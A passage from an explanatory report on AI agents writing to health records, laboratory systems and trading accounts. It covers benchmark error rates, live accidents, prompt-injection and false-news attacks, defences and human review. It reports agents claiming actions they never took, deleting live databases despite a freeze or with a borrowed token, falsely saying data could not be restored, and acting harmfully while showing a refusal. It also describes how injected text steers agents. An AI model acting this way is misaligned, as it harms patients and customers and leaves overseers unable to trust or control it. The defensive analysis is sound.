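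The agent can also pick the right patient but enter a wrong value, unit or code, such as 30 milligrams instead of 30 micrograms. The model fills in each field with text that is likely in the context, and a wrong code can look as plausible as the right one. An agent can also make a different error each time it gets the same request. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Order*, ran 50 MedAgentBench tasks five times each with identical inputs. They tested two small open models at different temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At the higher temperature, Llama-3.1-8B placed orders in 43 of the tasks, and in 28 of these the clinical content changed between runs. The code differed in 23 tasks, a recorded value in 18, the drug in 5 and the dose in 3, with some overlap. The other model, Qwen3-4B, sometimes left an order out or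 sent it to the wrong address, but the clinical content of its orders never changed between runs in the main test.

An agent skips a check when it acts without first reading the information the action depends on. A language model can produce a plausible answer without looking anything up, by relying on its training data or the part of the record it has already read. *ToolFailBench* (2026) tests for this with 1,000 tasks in medicine, finance and three other fields. The tool returns a value different from what a model might expect, so an agent that skips the lookup or ignores the result gives a wrong answer.

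*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes a case in which a patient with severe liver disease had become confused, and agents had to say whether the record established the cause. The right answer was that data were missing, because the patient had fluid in the abdomen that doctors should have tested for infection but never did. Thirteen of the 16 agents gave a definite answer anyway. Seven ruled out infection based on blood cultures, urine cultures and a chest X-ray, none of which tested the fluid, a kind of shortcut that clinicians also take. The benchmark asks for conclusions, not writes, but an agent that ordered treatment on this basis would be acting as if the fluid had been tested.

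In a false completion, the agent reports an action that it never carried out. A model generates the sentence "I have sent the referral" separately from the tool call that sends it, so it can produce one without the other. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents that talk to patients, found agents claiming clinical actions without making the matching tool calls. Liu and colleagues found a closely related error in PhysicianBench, where Claude Opus 4.6 was managing a woman with adrenal insufficiency, a shortage of certain hormones. It listed an urgent cardiology referral in its written plan but never created it. The plan doesn't quite claim that the referral was sent, but a physician could easily assume so. Staff also forget referrals, but a person is probably much less likely to report having just sent one without ever opening the form.

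An agent may also act on out-of-date information, because the text it has already read does not change when the record does. Suppose it reads a potassium level of 3.2 at 9:00, a nurse gives a replacement dose at 9:05, and the agent orders another at 9:10. Each step looks right in the agent's log. People make the same mistake with printed lists and screens left open. The risk grows with the length of the task, and some agents run for hours or resume from a summary of earlier work.

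Finally, an agent can exceed its authority. A user may ask it only to investigate a problem, but its login also lets it make changes. The model may break a written instruction not to change anything if that helps it reach its goal, whereas the server will reject a change that the login has no permission to make. Employees also exceed their authority, but most know they could lose their jobs for it. An agent that meets an obstacle may simply try other tools until one works.

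Four of the six error types are therefore familiar from human data entry, while false completion and unauthorised action take a more unusual form with agents. PhysicianBench does not compare agents with staff on the same tasks, which would be needed to tell whether agents make any of these errors more often.

### Scores on short tasks

MedAgentBench has 300 tasks written by two physicians. Half only require the agent to find information, such as a magnesium level, and the rest require an action, such as recording a blood pressure or ordering a referral. In the original test, published in 2025, Jiang and colleagues gave each of 12 models one attempt per task. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, completed 85.33% of the reading tasks and 54% of the action tasks, or 69.67% overall.

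That gap suggests that writing is harder than reading, but not all the other models fit the pattern. Gemini 1.5 Pro completed 71.33% of the action tasks but only 52.67% of the reading tasks. Some action tasks also require no write. If the potassium level is above the threshold, the agent should order nothing, so an agent that places too few orders can still pass some of them.

Scores have since risen a great deal. According to Bellibatlu and colleagues, a second version of the benchmark's agent software reached 91% with GPT-4.1. It had a new prompt, worked examples, a memory and tools that wrote the web requests for the agent. Many of the first version's remaining failures may therefore have come from incorrectly formatted requests.

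*Cura 1T* (2026), which presents a health-care model, reports similar findings. Its base model often identified the right clinical action, but the server rejected the entry because a required field was missing, a code was wrong or the content did not fit the request. The developers trained the model on artificial examples that involved the same kinds of write but new patients. They also corrected a fault in their test set-up. A version specialised for this benchmark rose from 84.7% to 97.3%. The released model scored 94.0%, compared with 93.7% for the best general-purpose model tested.

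These are the highest scores for MedAgentBench, but they are the developers' own figures and combine reading and writing. The 94% is less informative about forms the model hasn't practised, because it was trained on the test's write patterns. Still, the 2025 result doesn't show that agents today fail at almost half of simple record updates.

### Scores on longer tasks

PhysicianBench, published in May 2026, is much harder. In a typical task, the agent has to search a patient's history, interpret the findings, place several orders and write a plan. Liu and colleagues divided the 100 tasks into 670 checkpoints. A medication order passes only if it has the right drug, dose and frequency. A language model grades most of the reasoning and written documents against a physician-approved list.

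GPT-5.5 did best, fully completing 46.3% of the tasks on an average run. Claude Opus 4.6 came second with 31.7%, and the best open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, reached 18.7%. GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, so later models may do better.

A failed task does not necessarily include a dangerous order. Tasks have 6.7 checkpoints on average, and missing one is enough to fail. If GPT-5.5 had an independent 89% chance of passing each checkpoint, its task score would be about 46% (0.89^6.7 ≈ 0.46). The checkpoints are not independent, because an early mistake often causes later ones, but the calculation shows how quickly small error rates compound over a long task.

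Liu and colleagues break down failed checkpoints by type, but do not report separate success rates for reading and writing. For GPT-5.5, 10.0% of failures were in finding data, 42.5% in clinical reasoning, 19.4% in carrying out actions and 28.1% in documentation. The 19.4% is a share of all failures, not the percentage of writes that GPT-5.5 got wrong. Across all 12 models, actions accounted for about 14% to 21% of failures. Most of the action failures that Liu and colleagues examined in GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 were orders that appeared in the agent's note but not in the record.

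Reliability was lower than the average score suggests. GPT-5.5 completed 28% of tasks in all three runs and about 57% in at least one, so for nearly 30% of the tasks, success depended on which run a physician got.

### Choosing an action at all

An agent also has to decide whether to act. *GPAgentBench-2K* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turns 2,428 real visits to general practitioners into simulated consultations. The agent can question and examine the patient, order tests, diagnose, treat or refer the patient to a specialist. These choices do not create entries in a health record, so the benchmark tests the decision that comes before a write.

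Chen and colleagues gave 16 models between two and six of these actions and supplied in advance any information the missing actions would have produced. Diagnostic accuracy fell by up to 21 percentage points as the number of actions grew. Adding the choice of tests lowered accuracy the most, by an average of 7.0 points.

Claude Opus 4.7 had the best diagnostic accuracy, at 70.0%, but failed to refer 67.2% of the patients who needed a specialist. Kimi K2.6 diagnosed 56.7% of cases correctly and missed fewer referrals (40.3%), but it sent away 71.8% of the patients whom the general practitioner could have treated. A hospital that compared only diagnostic accuracy would choose Opus and might overlook the missing referrals, because they leave no wrong entry in the record.

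In the simulation, another language model played the patients, consultations ended after ten turns, and the software ruled out actions that came in the wrong order. An agent in real use might gather more information, but it could also make some of the mistakes that the software prevented.

### What a pass does not check

MedAgentBench doesn't execute writes, so it can hide errors that a real server would return. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested this by sending the same referral to two addresses on the server that the benchmark uses. The server created the referral at one address and rejected it at the other, but the benchmark would have given the agent a success message both times. In real use, an agent that saw the error could correct the address. None of the passing runs in their study used an address that the server would refuse, so the problem affected the feedback agents received more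 than which agents passed.

The grader also doesn't always check whether the agent consulted the record. In three of the five groups of tasks that can involve a write, it evaluates only the request that the agent sent, so an agent that guessed correctly would also pass.

Chatrath and colleagues measured how often agents reached the right answer in clinical investigations while taking shortcuts their clinicians had prohibited. The best system gave the right answer in 76.1% of cases. When they counted an answer only if the agent had taken none of these shortcuts, scores fell by 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell the most, from 72.7% to 57.9%.

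PhysicianBench does execute the agent's writes, so a pass is more meaningful. But a program that checks for the expected order may miss an additional one that the patient didn't need. *MedHarnessBench* (2026) combines PhysicianBench with two other tests, for 342 tasks in all. It also examines how the agent worked, including whether it confirmed important conditions before acting and checked the record afterwards.

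Repeating a task exposes errors when an agent is inconsistent, as Llama was in the study by Bellibatlu and colleagues. But in CliniCARE-Bench, systems mostly repeated their own wrong answers, so an agent can give the same answer every time and still be wrong.

### When the agent's tools fail

Most benchmarks give agents tools that work. Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, took tasks from MedAgentBench and introduced six kinds of fault:

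- the server rejects a search term because its interface has changed;
- a request fails temporarily;
- the server returns an old result;
- it returns another patient's data;
- a preliminary result conflicts with the final one;
- a write times out, and the agent can't tell whether the server stored it.

Zhan and colleagues tested eight small open models, one in two settings. The test set had 255 tasks, 60 of which required a write, and 806 combinations of a task and a fault. A run counted as a success only if the answer was right, the record contained every required change and the agent had made no forbidden changes. On tasks that a model could solve without faults, it failed in 32.2% to 67.8% of runs with faults.

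They also built MedGuard, a conventional program that sits between the agent and its tools. It retries failed searches, checks that results belong to the right patient, and replaces old or preliminary data with the final result. After a timeout, it checks the record before repeating a write, to avoid duplicates. The table shows the effect on five of the models. The last two columns count runs with a forbidden change, out of 202 runs in which the task required a write.

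| Model | Success without faults | Success with faults | With faults and MedGuard | Forbidden changes | Forbidden changes with MedGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.3% | 51.2% | 75.9% | 36 | 13 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 70.2% | 47.5% | 75.6% | 73 | 48 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 59.2% | 37.5% | 46.0% | 67 | 5 |
| Phi-4-mini | 23.5% | 6.7% | 14.1% | 22 | 71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.3% | 7.6% | 13.5% | 125 | 174 |

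MedGuard, a safeguard for read operations, helped every model complete more tasks, but Phi and Llama also made more forbidden changes with it. This may be because weak agents that get past a failed search go on to attempt a write and get it wrong.

Zhan and colleagues also gave agents a checklist for verifying the patient, the evidence and the outcome of each write, but it was much less effective than MedGuard. Qwen3.5's success rate with faults was 53.8% without the checklist, 51.2% with it and 71.8% with MedGuard. For GPT-OSS-20B, the three figures were 70.0%, 69.4% and 92.2%. The checklist did help Ministral, but only about a third as much as MedGuard did.

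In another set of tasks, where agents acted on data from a different source, the same program, MedGuard, reduced Qwen3.5's forbidden changes from 12 to none but also reduced its successful runs from 481 to 297 out of 732. A hospital that counted only forbidden changes would have recorded this as an improvement. MedGuard had replaced the server's detailed error messages with a general one, and the agent kept sending the same invalid request and often never made the required write.

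### Accidents in live systems

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from the programming platform Replit. He had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent was not to change anything without his permission. According to Lemkin's posts at the time, the agent deleted the live database anyway, including records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. It also told him, wrongly, that he could not restore the data.

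The agent was not authorised to make this deletion. The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent's access to the live database still allowed deletion. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the platform would automatically separate development databases from live ones. With that separation, an agent working on the application could have deleted only a test copy.

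A similar accident happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote that an agent in the programming tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a credentials problem while working in a test environment. It looked for another access token, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume at the hosting company Railway. Crane said the deletion took nine seconds. The volume held the live database and its backups.

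The agent again went beyond its task. It also did not check that the volume belonged only to the test environment. According to Crane, PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that the token could also delete volumes. A token limited to domains would have prevented the deletion, as would a confirmation step at Railway that the agent could not complete by itself.

In both cases, the agent apologized and explained what it had done wrong, and news reports widely quoted the apologies. These explanations are weak evidence of the cause, because a model asked why it deleted a database writes a plausible explanation from the conversation so far, much as it would for somebody else's mistake. The commands in the log are more reliable evidence.

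In the third accident, in February 2026, a user on X asked Lobstar Wilde, a bot with its own crypto wallet, for a donation worth a few hundred dollars. The bot sent its entire holding of a token named after it, worth about $250,000 on paper. Its creator, Nik Pash, said the bot had restarted after a fault and lost track of what was in its wallet, so it overlooked tokens it had received earlier when it sent the balance. Some observers suspected a misplaced decimal point instead.

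According to Pash, the bot acted on out-of-date information. If the observers were right, it entered a wrong value. Rechecking the balance might have prevented an error caused by out-of-date information, but not necessarily a wrong entry. A limit on the size of each transfer, enforced by the wallet's software, would have stopped the transfer in either case.

There is no known public account of a comparable accident with an agent in a LIMS, an MES or an EHR. This is only weak evidence that such accidents don't happen, because few agents have standing permission to write to these systems, and a hospital or drug maker has less reason than a software founder to describe a mistake on social media. Staff may also correct a wrong entry without learning that an agent made it.

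Developers have not solved the problem of unauthorised action in their newest models either. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that in September 2026 OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI evidently considered the problem serious enough to delay a product, but the decision does not show how often a model already on sale would overstep its task in a hospital or a brokerage account.

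### Why test scores are not error rates in use

An agent's overall error rate depends on its mix of tasks. If one kind of task makes up a share *w* of the agent's tasks, and the agent gets a share *e* of those wrong, its overall error rate is the sum of *w* × *e* over all the kinds. Benchmarks measure *e* for tasks their designers chose, often because they are difficult, but they don't measure *w* for any particular hospital.

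An agent's overall error rate depends on how often its tools fail, and MedToolFault assigned a fault to every run in its main comparison. Suppose an agent gets 1% of ordinary tasks wrong and 50% of those in which a tool fails. If tools fail in 0.5% of tasks, the overall error rate is about 1.2%. If they fail in 5% of tasks, it is about 3.5%. In a hospital with 2,000 agent writes a day, the same agent would make about 25 errors a day at the lower failure rate and about 69 at the higher one.

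Benchmark failures also differ from errors in hospital records. PhysicianBench fails a task for a missing detail in a note as well as for a missing prescription. In a hospital, the missing detail may not matter, and a physician may add the prescription before signing. An agent's drafts will therefore usually have a higher error rate than the entries that take effect. Under a standing permission, the two rates are closer, because only the receiving system can stop a bad write before it takes effect.

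The models differ too. Zhan and colleagues tested models small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers, as did Bellibatlu and colleagues, who warn that their rates do not generalise. A leading model might make far fewer mistakes. But public benchmarks can overstate the ability of a model that saw the tasks in training, and real records contain local codes and habits that no benchmark covers.

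The accidents can't provide an error rate either, because nobody knows how many similar writes went well. To estimate one, a hospital has to have the agent draft writes for the hospital's own requests, without executing them, and have people check the drafts against the record. If *n* representative drafts contain no serious error, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. So 300 drafts with no serious errors are compatible with a rate of one in 100, and showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 drafts with no serious errors.

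## Can an outsider steer what an agent writes?

An outsider may be able to get a wrong entry into a hospital's records without a login. Agents read text from outside the organisation, such as referral letters, customers' comments on samples, suppliers' documents and news items. Whoever writes that text may be able to influence what the agent does next.

### How text becomes an instruction

A language model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text. When an agent handles a referral, the model receives the hospital's rules, the physician's request, the patient's chart and the referral letter together. Developers can mark which parts are instructions and train models to respect the marks, but models still sometimes obey instructions in the letter. Security researchers call this prompt injection. A conventional program that imports the same letter just stores it in a text field,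 and unless the program has a flaw, no wording in the letter can make it order a drug.

*The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) distinguishes direct injection, where the attacker types into the model's input, from indirect injection, where the attacker's text is in a document, email, record or tool response that the agent reads. Indirect injection is the greater concern here because the attacker needs no access to the agent. The injected text can affect which tool the agent picks, what values it enters and how it interprets earlier results.

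### Borrowed permissions

A chatbot that reads a manipulated referral letter can only give the physician a misleading answer, but an agent with permission to order drugs can act on the letter. The letter's author, who has no rights at the hospital, can then in effect use the agent's permission. This is the "confused deputy" problem again, except that the person misusing the agent doesn't have to be one of its users.

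The server can't distinguish an order that an outsider induced the agent to write from a legitimate one. It receives a well-formed order from an agent with a valid token, so the order passes the permission check and validation, and the audit trail shows the agent acting for the physician.

The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *The hidden dangers of agentic AI deployments* (2026) describes the Rule of Two, which says an agent should have at most two of three capabilities in one session: processing untrustworthy input, accessing sensitive systems or private data, and changing something or communicating externally. If it needs all three, a person should approve its actions or another robust check should apply.

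Many of the agents described so far need all three. Heidi II can work in a practice's inbox and health record and prepare messages, but a clinician signs its drafts. An outside agent connected to Robinhood that reads the news, sees the customer's whole portfolio and trades without confirmation would break the rule, unless the separate account counts as a robust check.

### False text in medical records

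In *Why Trust Your Agent?*, Kearns (2026) attacked an application that writes medical reports. The tests used synthetic patient records and five small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In the original design, a single agent had access to every tool. Kearns then divided the work among several agents, gave each a list of permitted tools that conventional software enforced, and added a filter for suspicious text. Kearns placed the attack text either in the free-text fields of a patient's record or in the stored X-ray records that the application looks up for comparison. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

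| Attacker's aim | Original design | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Make the agent use a tool it shouldn't | 28.0% | 0% |
| Replace the report's content | 40.0% | 0% |
| Reveal data or hidden instructions | 12.9% | 4.3% |
| Change the Covid-19 result, through X-ray records | 48.0% | 20.0% |
| Change the Covid-19 result, through free-text fields | 76.7% | 73.3% |

The redesign stopped seven attacks meant to misuse a tool. In six of them, the model still attempted the forbidden call, and the software blocked it. But an attacker who wants a false diagnosis doesn't need a forbidden tool, because stating a diagnosis is part of the agent's job. Two false notes written in a physician's style succeeded against every model in both designs. The filter rejected only two of the 20 texts that Kearns put in the free-text fields.

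In a third kind of attack, a logged-in user altered the request on its way to the server. This succeeded in 59% of trials against the original design. Kearns eliminated the attack by having the server assemble the model's input, which is standard practice in web security.

Kearns alone designed the defences and scored the attacks. He ran each attack once per model and design, and grouped the attacks by aim only after seeing the results. The individual percentages are therefore rough, but the gap between attacks aimed at misusing tools and those aimed at changing diagnoses is large. The attacks may succeed less often on larger models.

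Having several agents discuss a medical case may do little to protect against false text. In *The Model Knows Better*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) added one misleading passage to each of a set of medical exam questions and counted how often this changed a correct answer to the attacker's choice. With the open model Qwen3.8-27B, this happened in 28.7% of cases for a single model and 26.8% for a team called MDAgents. With Llama-3.3-70B, the rates were 52.2% for the single model and 60.9% for the team. All the agents in a team read the same passage, so most of them may make the same mistake and outvote the rest.

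Sakib and colleagues also tested seven existing defences. The best ones stopped passages that openly gave the model instructions. But a false note that claimed the support of specialists contained no instruction for a filter to find. Even with the defence that worked best against it, the note succeeded against the Qwen team in 31% of cases and the Llama team in 44%.

When they asked a model that had accepted such a passage to check it separately against the patient's findings, it rejected the passage in 84–89% of cases. Their defence, based on this result, separates findings, such as symptoms and test results, from judgments, such as diagnoses and recommendations, and removes any judgment that the findings don't support. Attack success on the exam questions fell to 3.7–7.4%, with almost no loss of accuracy on unaltered cases. The defence was less effective for free-text recommendations, where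 12–20% of answers were still harmful, down from 27–33%.

This defence relies on the findings being true. If an attacker invents a potassium reading instead of a diagnosis, the model may treat the reading as evidence.

Both studies measured reports and answers, not orders in a health record. But an agent that accepts a false diagnosis may well order treatment for it.

### False news and trading agents

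Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, found that a trading agent was much easier to mislead with false information than with instructions. They built a simple agent on GPT-4o-mini, an older small model, and had it make about 10,000 simulated decisions on 15 US stocks. Injected instructions changed its decision in 14% of attempts. Invented news did so in 62%, and in those cases the agent was still doing its job of trading on the news. Two short invented stories worked every time on all 15 stocks.

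The attacker in this test could only post publicly and knew nothing about the agent's model or instructions. However, Wang and Saxena counted any change in the action or number of shares as a success, so the 62% includes more than reversed trades.

The agent responded to how credible a story looked. A story that had always steered the agent no longer did so when Wang and Saxena removed surface signs of credibility but kept the claim. The agent's plans also mattered, since a false panel of market indicators changed 91% of decisions when the agent was about to hold a share, but only 12% when it was about to buy.

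A larger model, GPT-4o, completely resisted some kinds of false information, but invented events misled it 93% of the time, and GPT-5 did no better. Having agents debate each other left the attack success rate at 74%. A hierarchy with a single trading agent at the end reduced it to 9%, although the false story still appeared in the other agents' output. A low attack success rate alone doesn't show that a defence is useful, since an agent that ignored all news would also resist false news. Wang and Saxena therefore want defences tested at a fixed rate of false alarms.

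Newer models have the same weakness. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash each sold their entire holding after one false headline.

Other financial tasks may be better protected. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, tested agents in more than 50 simulated environments, including copies of Gmail, PayPal and Robinhood. Attacks worked less often in payment and shopping systems than in email and calendars. This is consistent with the trading results, because an unauthorised payment is outside the user's request, while selling on bad news is often what a trading agent is for.

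Even the most resistant system in that test, Claude Code, failed in about a quarter of the attacks. An automated attacker had refined these attacks over repeated attempts, so the rate is a poor guide to how often a typical attack would work. Agents built with OpenAI's and Google's toolkits often carried out a harmful action and then refused the request, which is more worrying for systems of record because a reviewer who read only the refusal would think nothing had happened.

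### Tests and real attacks

All these results come from tests. There is less evidence about attacks on products in use. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) cites a paper whose title calls EchoLeak the first real-world "zero-click" prompt injection exploit in a production system. A zero-click exploit works without the victim clicking on anything. Such an exploit shows that a product was vulnerable, but not that criminals used it. In their DTap paper, Chen and colleagues refer to a growing number of real incidents in which attackers manipulated agents, including some with deleted data and unauthorised transactions.

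None of these studies documents an outsider using injected text to change a LIMS, an MES, a health record or a brokerage account. That doesn't rule out such attacks, and a manipulated entry may look like one of the accidental errors described earlier.

False news moved markets before language models could trade. In 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and reported explosions at the White House. According to Wang and Saxena, the S&P 500 lost an estimated $136 billion within three minutes.

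### Tool servers and stolen tokens

An attacker can also steer an agent through its tools. The model reads an MCP server's tool descriptions and replies, so a malicious or compromised server can inject text both before the agent chooses a tool and after it uses one. In Chen and colleagues' DTap tests, injection through tools worked more often than injection through emails and other content.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six cyber agencies in five countries, describes further risks. Attackers can publish a malicious tool under a name close to a legitimate one. A misleading description can also steer an agent's choice, because agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions. If a laboratory has two tools for registering samples, its agent could use the wrong one because that tool's description sounds better.

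A list of approved tools blocks new ones that a compromised server adds. But Kearns points out that the list doesn't detect a change in what an approved tool does. The laboratory would also have to pin each tool to a specific version and check that its definition hasn't changed.

An attacker with a stolen access token can send requests straight to the server in the agent's name, without fooling the model. These requests bypass the agent's instructions and any approval step that exists only in the agent's software, but the server's own checks still apply. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that tokens are easier to steal when they never change, when several agents share them or when organisations store them carelessly.

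A token that grants too much access makes any of these attacks worse. In the guidance's example, an attacker who compromises a minor tool can use a purchasing agent's wide access to change contracts and approve payments. A thief could likewise have used PocketOS's domain token to delete its database.

### What each defence leaves open

Narrow permissions limit the damage. If an agent can only order potassium for patient 4471, a manipulated letter can't make it order an opioid or change another patient's chart. The letter could still make the agent order the wrong dose.

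A developer can also separate the part that reads untrusted text from the part that can write. Kearns describes a published design called CaMeL, which derives the steps of a task from the user's request alone. Text that the agent reads later can supply values but can't add steps, and the software tracks where each value may go. In the potassium task, a letter in the chart couldn't add a second drug, but a false reading could still change the dose. In a general test, CaMeL solved most tasks with provable security, though it was less useful than an unrestricted agent. The design is poorly suited to requests whose steps have to come from the text being read, such as when a physician asks an agent to arrange whatever the referral letter recommends.

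Fixed limits outside the model, such as a cap on trade size or drug dose, work however convincing the false text is. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, a false headline crashed a simulated market in every run with 400 agents, because they all sold at once. Hard loss limits and an automatic halt that didn't wait for the model prevented these crashes. None of the seven academic trading systems with published code enforced a loss or position limit outside the model, and none could place real orders, so whoever connects one to a broker has to add the limits. An attacker can still cause harm with actions that stay below a limit, especially if the agent can repeat them.

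A reviewer can stop a write that passes all these checks, but needs something to compare it with. Kearns notes that a manipulated report looks like a normal one. If the approval screen shows only the agent's summary, the false text may have shaped the summary too. Kearns suggests having conventional software copy test results directly into the report, so that the model can't alter them, but hasn't tested this. The software could also copy the patient's number and latest potassium reading onto the approval screen. The next section covers how often reviewers catch errors.

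### The May 2026 joint guidance

The US, UK, Australian, Canadian and New Zealand agencies published their guidance on 1 May 2026. They recommend that organisations use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, never give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and consider whether a simpler solution would do. The guidance is not legally binding. For factories, it refers readers to separate December 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology.

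The agencies' advice on permissions largely matches NIST's principles: a separate identity for each agent, minimal and temporary access, and logs that agents can't alter. The agencies also want the system to check permission at every request, not just when the agent starts. Organisations should keep a list of approved tools and versions, with plainly worded descriptions.

The agencies also want a person to approve high-impact actions. The system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, because an outsider could manipulate an agent that makes this decision into skipping approval. Organisations should give agents little autonomy at first, extend it gradually and be able to return to a known good state.

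The advice to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks would, if taken literally, rule out drug orders, batch releases and many trades. But the same document explains how to control high-stakes actions, so the agencies evidently expect some organisations to use agents for them.

For actions with moderate stakes, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest having several agents approve the action, without necessarily involving a person. But in studies by Sakib and colleagues and by Wang and Saxena, agents that read the same false text often agreed on the wrong answer. An approving agent would be more useful if it checked the proposed write against the original record and never saw the letter or news item that prompted the write.

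## Can a reviewer catch a bad write?

Having a person sign off on drafts or approve each write only works if that person notices errors in time. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors that Biro and colleagues had planted in them. Software can also review an agent's work, using either fixed rules or an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether another model's actions were correct and safe.

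### How people respond to wrong suggestions

People tend to accept a computer's suggestions even when other information contradicts them, which psychologists call automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave correct ratings 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Reviewers may come to trust an agent that is usually right in the same way.

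Some reviewers would have made the same mistake as the AI without seeing its suggestion. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians' first diagnosis matched a wrong AI suggestion in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) when they could see it, and in 19 of 47 (40%) when the software hid it. The difference could be due to chance.

Reviewers may resist wrong advice better if they form their own view first. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged whether more than 25% of the cells in a sample were tumour cells, and then saw an AI estimate. Wrong advice made them abandon a correct judgment in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. The 560 include cases where the advice was right, so the rate for wrong advice alone must be higher. The advice corrected a wrong judgment in only 29 cases.

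These experiments tested advice on a diagnosis or a measurement. Someone who approves an agent's order makes a similar judgment, but may see only a patient, a drug and a dose. The physicians in Utah's prescription trial disputed 9% of the recommended renewals, but the published results don't show how many bad ones they missed.

### Time, effort and volume

In the pathology experiment, time pressure didn't change how often experts gave up a correct judgment, but it seemed to make their errors larger.

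The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if doing so took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI. Reviewers may therefore let more errors through if an approval screen has one button to accept an order but a long form to change it.

When a reviewer tells the model to correct a draft, the correction can introduce new errors. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine ophthalmologists answered 144 questions about cataract surgery. They wrote some answers from scratch, edited some AI drafts themselves, and told the model how to change others. Instructing the model took less effort than editing directly, but it was less precise and introduced errors. A physician who tells an agent to correct a dose should therefore check the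 whole order again.

Review can remove many errors if reviewers have time. According to the review article *For the record*, human review reduced the rate of clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit an AI-generated note. A single scheduled task in Heidi II can produce dozens of drafts, and editing 40 at that pace would take three hours.

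In practice, physicians change little of what the AI drafts. In the field study *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, which had editing data for 960 AI-drafted notes, physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words and left 143 notes untouched. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%, so some probably read more critically than others, though few edits can also mean that the draft was good.

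Some drafts only give reviewers more to read. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health-care workers in New York used 19.4% of the replies that an AI system drafted. The system drafted a reply to every patient message, including the 80% that staff never answered.

### Why a draft can look complete

A reviewer can see a wrong dose on the screen, but to notice that the agent left out a referral, they must work out from the chart what the draft should contain, which is close to doing the task again. In three audits that Fox and colleagues cite, omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors in AI-drafted clinical notes.

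A mention elsewhere can hide the gap, as with the cardiology referral that Claude Opus 4.6 put in its plan but never created.

It isn't clear whether omissions are harder to catch than other errors. *For the record* suggests that they are, but the physicians in Biro and colleagues' study caught both at about the same rate. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit of 50 drafts found one invented procedure and six omissions. Five of six physicians removed the invented procedure, and the least experienced one left it in. The omissions may have mattered less, because 21 of 36 notes physicians wrote by hand left out the same items.

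Physicians also filter drafts by choosing which ones to use. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used an automated system to count errors in 1,570 drafts. The 132 drafts that clinicians used averaged 0.27 errors each, compared with 0.69 for the rest. However, the used drafts failed to tell a patient to seek more urgent care 1.1 percentage points more often. That difference amounts to one or two messages, so it is weak evidence that clinicians overlook this error.

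The evidence is stronger for language models. Fox and colleagues made 500 pairs of clinical notes, each with one correct note and one containing a single error, and had eight versions of an LLM judge score them. The judges ranked the two notes correctly in 79–94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered statement, but in only 50–63% when it was a missing fact, where guessing would give 50%.

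Detection improved when the model first listed the facts from the consultation and then looked for each one in the note. One method of this kind found 24.6% of the omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of correct notes. Another found 36.9%, with 6.2% false alarms. Both still missed most omissions, and neither worked reliably if the note mentioned the missing fact somewhere else. (Fox and colleagues work at Composo, a company that runs such judges.)

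### Planting errors in agents' work

In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) tested whether LLM judges can recognise bad actions in a health record. Two open models each made two attempts at MedAgentBench's 300 tasks and at 15 new ones on replacing potassium or magnesium. Ghafouri then selected 193 correct runs that passed both the benchmark's grader and a stricter rule-based checker. The agents produced 137 of these runs. The other 56 were scripted, and they include almost all the selected runs with a medication order.

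Ghafouri copied these runs and put one error into each copy, such as a tenfold dose or another patient's number. This produced 416 faulty runs covering eight types of error. Six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, judged each faulty run and its correct original separately.

The share of errors that a judge catches says little on its own, because a judge that flags everything will catch them all. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, found almost exactly that in a simulated customer-support desk, where a small model flagged 99% of the faulty runs but also all 100 correct ones. Mohammadi and Ghafouri therefore measure paired discrimination:

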